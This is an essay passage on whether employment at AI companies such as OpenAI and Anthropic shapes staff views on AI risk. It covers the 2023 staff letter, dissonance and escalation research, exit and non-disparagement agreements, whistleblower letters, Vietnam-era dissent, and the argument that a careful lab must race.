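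Later accounts suggest that the staff were less united than the 94% signing rate implies. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said that he hadn't signed the letter and that there had been pressure to sign. However, he had fallen out with the company by the time he described the pressure. He agreed that the board should resign, but objected that the letter didn't insist on an independent board to replace it. Thezvi thought that if many of those who refused to sign had left within six months, they had at best felt unwelcome or come to see their work as harmful. That may be so, but only about 45 people hadn't signed by the Tuesday, and they could have left for many reasons.

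Some signers apparently didn't want to carry out the threat. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which retold a Business Insider report, described current and former staff as reluctant to join Microsoft because they disliked its more bureaucratic culture and feared losing money. If they expected the board to give in, signing was a way to save the company they already worked for at little risk to themselves.

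OpenAI's employees had a lot of money to lose. Before Altman's dismissal, the company had been arranging a tender offer at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times its April valuation of $28 billion. Shares worth $2 million at the new price would have been worth about $650,000 at the old one, and perhaps nothing if the company collapsed. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that private trading in the shares dried up on the Friday of the dismissal, and that some investors were considering writing their holdings down to zero, apparently to pressure the board. After Altman returned, the sale went ahead, and staff got an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to take part, according to the personnel-news site HRKatha.

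Loyalty to Altman and colleagues, fear for the company, pressure from other staff and the share sale all gave people a reason to sign. So did an honest judgement that the board had acted badly, which even Aschenbrenner shared. Comparing employees who had many shares to sell with recent recruits who had almost none wouldn't do much to isolate the effect of money, because nearly everyone signed. If 200 of the 770 employees had nothing to sell, at least 155 of them must have signed, since only 45 employees didn't. Those 155 might have signed out of loyalty, or because they hoped to sell shares in a later year.

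Loyalty and money also overlapped as motives. A new recruit with no shares who refused to sign would have been putting her friends' savings at risk, and they would have known it. The letter also doesn't prove that working at OpenAI had changed anyone's view of AI risk. A signer could have feared advanced AI as much as ever and still thought it more dangerous for the whole staff to move to Microsoft, where OpenAI's non-profit board would have no power over them.

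### When loyalty strengthens dissent

Close ties among colleagues can also help them resist an employer. In Van Maanen and Schein's theory, newcomers who train together may develop solidarity and resist the organization as a group. A safety team could do the same, since its members can check one another's worries, share the risk of complaining, and make it embarrassing for any of them to go quiet.

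Something like this happened at OpenAI seven months after the staff letter, when a group of current and former employees jointly and publicly warned about the company's conduct. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, accused it of "recklessly racing" to be first to build AI as capable as people. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that his only specific complaint in the newspaper article about the warning was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. There is little public evidence, so it is hard to judge whether the group was right. But its members had clearly kept their concerns while working at OpenAI, and speaking together probably made it easier to go public.

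The commenter who disagreed with Ellen expected worried staff to pass their worries on to colleagues. The theory of socialization suggests how this could happen, since the effects of informal and individual training depend on the teacher. An engineer who joins Anthropic mainly for the salary and learns the job from colleagues who take catastrophe seriously could become more cautious than she would have been elsewhere. But she would also learn their blind spots, which matter most for decisions on which those colleagues already agree.

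Friends outside the company can also influence an insider, who may raise their doubts in meetings as easily as she repeats her employer's arguments to them. The exchange is unequal if she spends fifty hours a week with colleagues and two with those friends, and it does less good if the friends also work for AI companies or want to. Even so, identification with an employer is a matter of degree, and a person who belongs to several groups has less to lose by displeasing one of them. People can also come to identify with groups outside their employer, as some Dutch financial supervisors did with the industry they oversaw.

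How these influences balance out at AI companies is unknown. No published survey or interview study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tracked how the same employees' views changed over time. The repeated questionnaires that Ashforth and Saks used would be a good model, though they sent the first one four months into the job, when some of the change may already have happened. A study of AI companies would need to question people while they were considering an offer, then follow both those who accepted and those who declined.

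## Cognitive dissonance and escalation of commitment

An insider's past decisions may also affect her judgement. If she has spent three years helping an AI company grow, she has a reason to believe that the company deserved her help, even if she has sold her shares and has few friends there. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when they have acted against their beliefs, and may change the beliefs to fit what they did. According to research on escalation of commitment, people who chose a plan may put more into it when it starts to fail. Later researchers have repeated the experiments behind both theories, with mixed results at best.

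### The $1 lie and the $20 lie

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Leon Festinger and J. Merrill Carlsmith, 1959) is the most famous test of dissonance theory. Students at Stanford spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of 12 spools, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter pretended that he was studying whether people perform differently when someone has told them to expect a good time, and that the assistant who usually told them this hadn't turned up. He offered the student either $1 or $20 (over $200 in today's money) to tell the next participant, who was actually working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. A control group did the tasks but wasn't asked to lie about them.

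Afterwards, an interviewer who seemed to be running a separate survey asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from -5 to +5. The control group's average rating was -0.45. Students who had lied for $20 averaged -0.05, which was not reliably different, and those who had lied for $1 averaged +1.35.

Festinger's explanation was that $1, unlike $20, isn't a good reason to tell a small lie. He added up everything that conflicts with an act (D) and everything that justifies it (C), and thought the discomfort depended on D/(D + C). As a made-up example, suppose D is 4. If a $1 payment makes C equal to 1, the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. If a $20 payment makes C equal to 12, the ratio is 4/16, or 0.25. A student paid $1 can't take back the lie, but he can reduce his discomfort by deciding that turning pegs was quite interesting.

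The experimenters secretly recorded the conversations, and raters found the students paid $20 slightly more persuasive, if anything, than those paid $1. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the $1 students tried harder to be convincing and so talked themselves into believing what they said.

The experiment was small, with 20 students in each group after the experimenters discarded the results of 11 others, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some of the 11 had become suspicious, but three had refused the job and two had told the woman the truth. People who refuse to lie are probably among the least likely to start believing the lie, so leaving them out may have made the effect look larger.

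### The replication in 39 laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay. Someone who could have said no can't blame the experimenter, so on the usual version of the theory he should feel more dissonance and change his mind more. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and included 3,822 in the main analysis. They modelled the design on a 1983 experiment with only ten people in each group.

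In most laboratories, two groups of students had up to five minutes to write arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees. The experimenter reminded one group that they were free to refuse and told the other to begin. A third group wrote about other policies the university should look into. The students who were reminded felt much freer to decline than those who were told to begin (6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale), but the reminder made no difference to their opinions. Support for higher fees afterwards, also on a nine-point scale, averaged 2.60 among those who had a choice, 2.66 among those who didn't, and 2.14 in the group that wrote about other policies.

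Arguing for a view they disliked moved students about half a point towards it, whether or not they felt free to refuse. Dissonance could explain this, and students who argued against their own opinion did feel more conflicted than the third group. But among those with a free choice, the students who felt most conflicted ended up liking the fee increase less, which doesn't fit well with the idea that discomfort drives the change. The students may instead have found some of their own arguments convincing.

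Critics objected that the students told to begin still felt fairly free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that nine earlier studies had reported even higher feelings of freedom in the equivalent group and still claimed to support the theory. Most of the roughly 100 earlier experiments they listed had fewer than 25 people per group. They agreed they hadn't disproved dissonance theory, since they had tested only one of the methods for studying it. They also didn't vary the payment, so the 1959 result has not been directly overturned.

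*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, draws on non-laboratory research into military conscription, fraternity hazing and religious groups whose prophecies failed. It concludes that people who were coerced into taking part, or made sacrifices to do so, generally didn't become more favourable to the cause, and that hazing didn't make fraternities more united.

The remaining effect is small but could still matter to AI staff. Someone who drafts her company's public case for releasing a model may spend weeks on the kind of writing the students did for five minutes. The replication measured opinions immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the effect would build up over those weeks or wear off by the next morning.

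### Staw's investment experiment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research and development, while others read that somebody else had chosen. Five years later in the story, students learned whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two.

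*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million, if it had done badly, but only 46.0%, or about $9.2 million, if it had done well. Bad news had a weaker effect on students who weren't responsible for the first choice. Staw's explanation was self-justification, meaning people spend more in the hope of proving they were right the first time.

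Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. Armstrong and his colleagues gave 365 students similar decisions about advertising and product design. In five of their seven comparisons, the students who got bad news put less into their original choice than those who got good news. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) used Staw's story with another 365 people, who gave more money to whichever project looked more promising. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

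The wider research supports the theory more. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues covered escalation in personal, business, political and gambling decisions. Researchers have found that several things strengthen escalation, including personal responsibility for the first decision and an initial preference for the chosen option. However, most of these experiments used imaginary money. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery ticket and then offered to swap it for a plainly better one, and 23% kept the original. But Bogdanov et al. (2026) describe a series of failed attempts to reproduce a similar effect for mental effort, which is mostly what a researcher invests.

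An obvious remedy is to give the next decision to someone who didn't make the last one. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tried this in a working organization and found conditional support for it (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*). It can't be a complete remedy, because people also escalate commitments they inherited. Whyte (1993) gives the example of the Johnson administration, which deepened American involvement in Vietnam although it wasn't responsible for the initial decision.

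### What the theories predict for a safety researcher

Suppose a safety researcher joined an AI company in 2023 and developed a method for making its models follow instructions. Customers liked the result, which helped the company grow tenfold. In March 2026 she writes a public defence of the company's latest release, despite having private doubts about it. In June, a new test suggests that her method hides dangerous behaviour instead of removing it.

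If dissonance is at work, her doubts about the release should fade in March or soon after, though she has learned nothing new about the model. The change should be fairly narrow. The students whom Festinger and J. Merrill Carlsmith paid $1 rated the tasks more favorably than the other students did, but didn't claim to have learned more from them. So she might come to approve of the release but remain just as worried about, say, the theft of the company's models.

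Escalation would show up in June. She would respond to the bad result by asking for more staff and another year to improve the method, while a colleague who hadn't helped choose it would be more willing to drop it. She could be as frightened of AI risk as ever and still put more of her effort into the wrong plan.

If she is learning, writing the defence should change her mind only if she comes across a good argument as she writes. The June result should make her less confident in the method, and her colleague about as much so. A good result would be a poor test of whether she is learning, because it would make almost anyone think better of the method.

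Even her request for another year wouldn't prove that she was escalating. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that Staw's students had too little information to know which division deserved the money, so neither choice was clearly a mistake. Her method may still be the best one available after a bad result, and she probably knows more than her colleague about how to fix it.

In an AI company, one decision leads to the next. Staw (1981) argued that when decisions form a series, people may keep weighing sunk costs that they ought to ignore, because each new choice reflects on the earlier ones. If a safety researcher admits in 2026 that her method doesn't work, she may have to ask whether the company should have released last year's model, and perhaps whether she should have joined.

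### Why good intentions might make it worse

If an engineer who took the job for the money decides that the company is dangerous, he can easily justify his work by saying that it pays well, much as the students paid $20 could tell themselves that it was a lot for a small lie. If a safety-minded insider comes to suspect that her work made AI more dangerous, a large salary is little comfort and may make her feel worse. In Festinger's terms, she has more dissonant cognitions, and she can't count the money as a consonant one.

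Self-serving bias over money predicts that a larger grant of shares should push its holder further towards the company's view. On Festinger's account, by contrast, a larger grant could leave a mercenary employee's beliefs unchanged, because it gives him a reason to stay that doesn't depend on the company being good. The two pressures could also cancel out, so finding no link between people's shares and their opinions wouldn't rule out either of them.

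The argument about altruism is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it on AI staff. The replication gives some reason for caution, because people who were given a choice changed their minds no more than people who weren't. Altruists can also relieve the discomfort in other ways, as the researcher could by moving to a different project, warning her colleagues about the method, or resigning. If she cares more about the outcome than about having been right, she might respond to bad news by changing course faster than the engineer would.

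### Testimony from people who stayed and people who left

No study follows AI staff from before they join, so the direct evidence is mostly what people say about themselves and their former colleagues. Much of it comes from people who have left.

Ilya Sutskever changed sides three days after he helped to dismiss Altman, which a simple version of escalation of commitment would not predict. He had strong reasons to defend his decision, but the damage from persisting was severe and obvious. Safety decisions seldom give such quick and clear feedback, so his reversal is weak evidence of what people do when a plan fails slowly.

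People who leave also have a choice to justify. Someone who resigns may give up shares, friends and interesting work, and would find it painful to conclude later that the company was reasonably careful. She may come to judge the company more harshly than she did on her last day, and remember having more doubts than she had. The same could happen to a person who turned down an offer, or to a critic who has spent years urging others to turn offers down.

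Dissonance theory would predict that Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his OpenAI shares hardened his opinion of the company. But he already had serious concerns when he made that choice, so it can't have caused them. The order of events is better evidence than guesses about his motives.

A critic who uses dissonance theory to dismiss everyone who stayed at Anthropic should be just as ready to use it against everyone who left OpenAI, and the replication's weak results don't justify much confidence in either case. A more useful test would compare what people say now with what they wrote at the time in emails, internal memos and comments on release decisions. But the companies hold most of those documents, and former employees often can't share them.

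## Confidentiality, exit agreements and self-censorship

Many former OpenAI employees had signed non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticize the company even with public facts. Until May 2024, they also couldn't disclose that the agreements existed. An outsider who noticed how few of them complained could easily have concluded that they were satisfied. Some probably were, but others were still worried and kept quiet because of a contract, a secrecy law or the hope of achieving more later.

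### OpenAI's exit agreements

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned in the same week of May 2024. Leike's first public explanation was "I resigned." On 17 May, Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* why people who left the company said so little. OpenAI asked them to sign a promise never to criticize it and never to mention the promise. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose all their vested equity. Piper pointed out that secrecy agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but that threatening to take away equity people have already earned is not.

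A post on the LessWrong forum, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, quoted more of the terms. Signers accepted liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke the agreement. They also promised not to interfere with the company's relations with its staff, suppliers or investors. According to the post, this promise forbade nearly anything that might lower OpenAI's value, but Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed, thought it only stopped people from stealing business relationships. In two cases that Vox examined for a second report, the papers expired after seven days, which added to the pressure on people deciding whether to risk what could be millions of dollars.

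Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticize the company. He had resigned because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He estimated that the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI at first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. The next day Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had included a provision for cancelling equity, and said that he hadn't known about it and should have. Within days, leaked documents showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers that gave the company such powers, Gizmodo reported. He may have signed without reading the clause, but the company had used the threat to get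 signatures. On 23 May OpenAI said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg (2024). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologized.

Hilton is a clear example of someone whose exit agreement constrained him without changing his views. After he was released from it, he said publicly that he had signed it about a year earlier "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", as quoted in The Decoder. Within weeks he also signed an open letter about the industry's secrecy. An outsider judging only by his public statements might have thought he became worried in the spring of 2024.

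Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, which tests AI models, didn't recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She had sold her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest, and she had assumed that the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. But she wanted a reputation for keeping promises, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. A concern like this can lead a conscientious person to honor a contract even if no court would enforce it.

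Barnes thought other things did more to suppress criticism. Ordinary confidentiality agreements prevent people from using what they saw inside a company, so even those released from non-disparagement agreements can criticize it only on the basis of public information. Companies can also retaliate informally, for example by becoming less willing to collaborate or by making life harder for a critic's colleagues. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

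The releases didn't end the silence at once. One former employee, who had left when OpenAI was still a non-profit, received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and had to ask the personnel department for permission to mention it. The LessWrong post estimated that over 500 people might have signed, but only five had publicly reported their release when it appeared. In the discussion, Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone whose agreement wasn't mutual. She had heard this from many former employees and wasn't surprised that most of them hadn't announced it.

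### Anthropic's secret agreements

Anthropic had used some of the same terms. Neel Nanda, a researcher who worked there for six months and left in mid-2022, received a cash payment under an agreement that forbade him to criticize the company or reveal the agreement. He had no shares that Anthropic could threaten to take away. He wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and hadn't seriously considered refusing the money.

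In the summer of 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to public claims about the company's non-disparagement agreements. He said that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He also said that the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, that former staff could now say they had signed them, and that it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. McCandlish initially described some of the old agreements as unclear about whether people could mention them, but Nanda replied that his had been explicit on this point. Anthropic released Nanda from his whole agreement when he asked.

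Nanda could have refused to sign and kept everything he had already earned, while an OpenAI employee who refused risked losing years of pay. But secrecy misled the public in both cases, because outsiders could not tell that former employees had to avoid criticizing the company to get or keep the money.

### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns except to the companies that might be failing to address them. Ordinary whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and much of what worried them wasn't yet illegal.

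The signers asked companies to accept four principles. A company should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested financial benefits. It should provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organization. It should support open criticism, including to the public, as long as people protect trade secrets. And it should not retaliate against those who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first.

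Seven of the letter's signers gave their names. Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, was the only named signer still at a leading AI company. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised to stop enforcing its gag on former staff. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

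People bound by confidentiality agreements would have struggled to supply the details that Platformer found missing from the warning. The Decoder noted that OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. Neither was the independent body staff had asked for.

On 1 July, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission about a formal complaint they had filed. They alleged that the company's employment, severance and secrecy agreements were illegally restrictive and could penalize workers who took concerns to federal regulators, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Senator Charles Grassley (2024) then asked Altman for the revised agreements and a record of every employee request for permission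 to give information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to approach any government agency, and that it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May.

*OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (BNN Bloomberg, 2024) reports that Kwon gave other senators a similar assurance, again with an exception for mutual agreements. The senators had also asked whether OpenAI would give up any power to exclude critics from tender offers. The company answered that it wouldn't cancel vested equity, which didn't address whether critics could sell their shares. Employees who keep shares in a private company but can't sell them still lose much of the benefit of owning them.

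The promises OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024 appear to hold in 2026, although exit agreements are private, so outsiders mostly cannot check. In October 2024, Anthropic added a limit on non-disparagement terms to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on which safeguards more capable models require. The company describes the governance commitments in the policy's third version as similar to the earlier ones. The Information reported that OpenAI had updated its whistleblower policy, following similar steps by Anthropic. Laws in California and the European Union now protect some disclosures. The AI Whistleblower Initiative still wanted to know exactly which research partners and contractors Anthropic's policy covered. Mutual non-disparagement agreements and ordinary confidentiality duties remain. New recruits can try to negotiate their own terms, as Carlsmith did with Anthropic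 over his public writing.

### Official secrecy

A company can release former employees from a non-disparagement agreement by email, as OpenAI did, but an official can't release herself from a secrecy law. Staff at a government AI institute may learn how a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and if the government classifies that information, disclosing it can be a crime. They would then risk prison, whereas someone who breaks an exit agreement risks her savings. The scientists at Los Alamos worked under similar secrecy during the war.

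The government can also forbid people to mention the order that silences them. American intelligence agencies have compelled telecommunications companies to hand over customers' data and keep quiet about it. Some companies responded with "warrant canaries", public statements that they had never received such a demand, which they could delete if one arrived. The post about OpenAI applied the same idea to former employees, since if those who were free to speak said so, the silence of the others would be more noticeable.

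The post mainly warned that people with secret obligations to OpenAI might hold senior jobs in government institutes, where they would have to judge the company's models. Geoffrey Irving, research director of the British institute, reported that he had never signed such an agreement, and Piper guessed that OpenAI had released anyone else on the post's list who had. Hilton argued that officials in these jobs already avoid attacking particular companies because they don't want to look partisan. That makes the contract matter less to what they say, but readers of their reports would still need to know about it.

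Secrecy can also stop doubters within a government from objecting to plans by keeping those plans from them. James C. Thomson's Atlantic essay *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) drew on his five years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House. He wrote that as questions about the war became more sensitive, senior generalists increasingly took them over from the experts, and that in a crisis they considered some briefing papers too sensitive even for specialists to review.

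### Vietnam and the effectiveness trap

Many of Thomson's colleagues kept quiet although nothing obliged them to. Others did speak, and their superiors made them comfortable. Thomson called this the "domestication of dissenters", and thought it satisfied both the dissenter's wish to stay in the group and the others' wish for a clear conscience. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, expressed doubts about the war and became its official devil's advocate. His colleagues periodically asked him to make his case. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for what was right, and they felt that they had listened, while the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed being his own boss's "favorite dove".

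The White House also used its doubters for public relations, because they were good at soothing critics. One colleague, who had worked on the region since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working days answering critics' letters, drafting conciliatory passages for speeches and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

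Ball spoke and was ignored, but the "effectiveness trap" keeps people from speaking at all. In Thomson's account, an official's most valuable asset is a reputation for being effective, which depends on training, style and connections. Too much dissent spoils it, so the official gives way on today's issue to have influence over a later one. Even rich and famous men near the end of their careers kept silent to avoid losing their connection with power.

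Putting off an objection until one has more influence is a hard habit to escape, because each delay looks sensible. Suppose that an insider can object openly only once, because she will lose most of her influence by doing so. She thinks an objection this year has a 10% chance of stopping a dangerous plan. She expects a promotion that would raise the chance to 12%, so she waits. A year later she compares 12% with 14.4% and waits again. She will never object as long as she expects to have more influence the next year.

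Her reasoning leaves out the risk that the opportunity will disappear, either because she loses her job or because her employer does something it can't undo. If that risk is *q* a year, waiting one more year makes sense only if 12% × (1 − *q*) is greater than 10%, so *q* must be below about 17%. She may also be wrong about the promotion. If the risk is 10% a year and her influence never grows, waiting five years reduces her chance of success from 10% to about 6%.

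Thomson thought the best opportunity to leave Vietnam came in 1964, when Johnson asked for a wide range of options for after the election. His advisers offered him bombing and two alternatives that nobody could take seriously. Doubters who were still holding back to preserve their influence had probably waited too long by then.

### When restraint works

Restraint can still be the right choice. Thomson conceded that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept silent or left before the autumn of 1966, and that an official who stays may prevent a few bad things. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman soon lost their seats. An insider who watched that happen could reasonably prefer a slower approach, especially if her managers had already changed some plans after she spoke to them privately.

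Independent testers have another reason to be discreet. Companies may let METR's staff examine more if they trust them to keep confidences and judge models fairly. Barnes's caution could then produce better information about dangerous models than a public attack would, but it could also make a tester reluctant to publish anything that might end the access.

Thomson's essay doesn't show how often restraint works. He took part in the events he describes, and nobody knows how the war would have gone if more officials had resigned. He also thought American officials found resignation especially hard because they had no parliamentary seat to return to. A safety researcher has more places to go, including universities, non-profits and rival companies, so the difficulty of leaving is a weaker excuse for her silence. It would count in her favour if she could point to a time when she had used some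 of her influence and accepted a loss as a result.

### Reading silence from outside

Suppose that 40 of the 100 people who leave a company have serious safety concerns. If a contract silences all but two of those 40, 98 people say nothing, and 38 of them, or 39%, are worried. An outsider can learn almost nothing from their silence, because that share is close to the 40% among everyone who left. If the company drops the contract and 20 of the 40 speak, 20 of the 80 who remain silent are worried, or 25%. Silence is better evidence that former employees are content when they can speak more freely, but it never proves that they are.

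Someone who assumes that every quiet insider has adopted their employer's views will therefore overestimate how many have. It would be just as careless to assume that they all secretly disagree, since, as Hilton pointed out, most people aren't inclined to disparage a former employer anyway.

Friendly statements are also weaker evidence of what former employees think when an agreement forbids criticism. When Sutskever left OpenAI, he wrote that he was confident it would build AI that was safe and beneficial. He may have meant it, but Piper later said that he was among those with a mutual non-disparagement agreement, which would have prevented him from publishing the opposite view.

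## The argument that a safer company must stay ahead

An insider who has sold her shares and signed no exit agreement may still defend her company's rapid growth, because she thinks it makes the world safer. She reasons that somebody will build advanced AI whatever she does, and that her company is more careful than its rivals. She also believes the company can influence those rivals, and find out what the newest models can do, only if its own models are about as good as theirs. She concludes that whatever keeps the company ahead also serves safety.

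Just as an employee may stay in her job because someone less careful might replace her, a company may argue that it must stay ahead of less careful competitors. An employee can accept the company's argument without changing her values. She can fear AI as much as she did on her first day and still approve a release she would once have opposed, since a delay might give the lead to a worse company. Many of Anthropic's recruits probably believed the argument before they applied, so its popularity there may reflect who joins more than how working there changes people's minds.

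### What company leaders have said

In July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Anthropic's belief that leading on safety requires a company to build advanced models itself, not just produce theory and white papers. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

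In this second version, the feared rival is a foreign government, chiefly China's. An American company could trust all its American competitors and still conclude that it must hurry, much as fear of a German bomb drew scientists to the Manhattan Project. The China version is harder to test from inside a company, because an AI researcher in San Francisco may have friends at OpenAI but probably knows little about Chinese plans. Amodei (2026) repeated the China version in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

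He rejects the crudest form of the argument, that a company should rush to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He explained that his "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them. He acknowledged that this works better for the leading company, that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that a company that is behind can still do it to some extent. If a company can set a good example from second place, the argument supports staying close to the front, but trying to be first needs a further reason.

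### A numerical test

In an invented example, a company puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it leads without racing, 15% if it leads by racing, and 20% if its rival leads. But it expects the rival to overtake it unless it races, so its choice is between 15% and 20%, and racing looks right.

Suppose the company has misjudged its rival, and the last figure should be 12%. Racing now looks wrong, because it would raise the risk from 12% to 15%. The company is just as careful as before, but its decision reverses when its estimate of the risk from its rival crosses 15%.

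The rival may be making the same calculation. Suppose the two companies are equally careful, and either would bring a 10% risk if it took its time and 15% if it hurried. Each knows its own intentions are good but estimates the risk from the other at 20%. Both therefore race, and the risk is 15% instead of 10%. Each can then point to the other's speed as proof that it was right to be suspicious.

Racing doesn't guarantee the lead, either. If the first company has a 60% chance of winning, and the risk is 15% if it wins and 25% if a hurried rival does, the total risk from racing is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 25%, or 19%. That is only slightly lower than the 20% risk of letting the rival lead, even by the company's own unfavorable estimate of the rival.

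The argument depends most on the estimate of the rival's risk, which is also among the easiest figures to bias, because nobody can measure these risks and outsiders seldom see how a rival makes its decisions. An employee who lowers that estimate from 20% to 14% loses her main justification for helping her company race, so she has a reason to keep distrusting the rival even if she owns no shares in her company.

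Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, disputes the idea that the companies are trapped. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that too many developers don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't much care about them. He said these developers would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, and he thought the overall result would be bad.

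If he is right, the 10% outcome was never available, and a careful company loses nothing by giving up on it. But the company still has to compare 15% with its estimate for the rival, so his reply leaves the reason for distrust in place and adds another judgement about competitors' motives. Several companies have publicly supported a slower pace since he made that judgement, so it is somewhat out of date. Such statements are easy to make, though, and he could still be right about how the companies would behave if one of them dropped out.

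### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh (2026) described this pressure first-hand in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, where he explained why he had left Anthropic about three months earlier. He joined in October 2024 to do research on training models to operate computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

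In his account, the company was at first unsure whether it should do research on making models more capable. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually it saw progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, as desirable. He thought competition had also weakened the company's safety policies. For example, it had removed a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. He grew disturbed by how strong a reason the company seemed to need before it would risk falling behind.

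Zarkesh then made much the same point as the numerical example. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of other developers, and he worried that this gave it an institutional incentive to think badly of them, especially Altman and OpenAI. The incentive affected him too. He was proud of his work and found it deeply unsettling that it might have made the world worse, a possibility that became harder to dismiss as he saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns. He questioned the company's effect on the world while he worked there, but didn't fully appreciate "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" until he left.

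*Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, relayed more of the letter from Business Insider. By its account, Zarkesh had called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there, but had not realized that its distrust might be turning important partners into enemies. What he saw as OpenAI's carelessness had frightened him, and he now thought he had also been too prejudiced against Altman. He urged his former colleagues to talk to more people outside the company.

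In his letter, he wrote that he believed Anthropic was founded on a sincere premise and that Dario Amodei cares immensely about the world. He credited the company with valuable safety research, important precedents for transparency, work with politicians on regulation and many public warnings about the risks. He also counted several recent decisions as real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. But he thought these were outweighed by its contribution to the race and by a hawkish attitude to China and to its own competitors that had made cooperation harder.

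This is one man's testimony, and he formed some of his views after hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, safety researchers and journalists. They may have influenced him as his old colleagues did, and like anyone who has resigned, he has a decision to justify. Still, he admits an error he would have had good reason to hide and names the evidence that changed his mind, so he does fairly well by the signs that separate learning from conversion.

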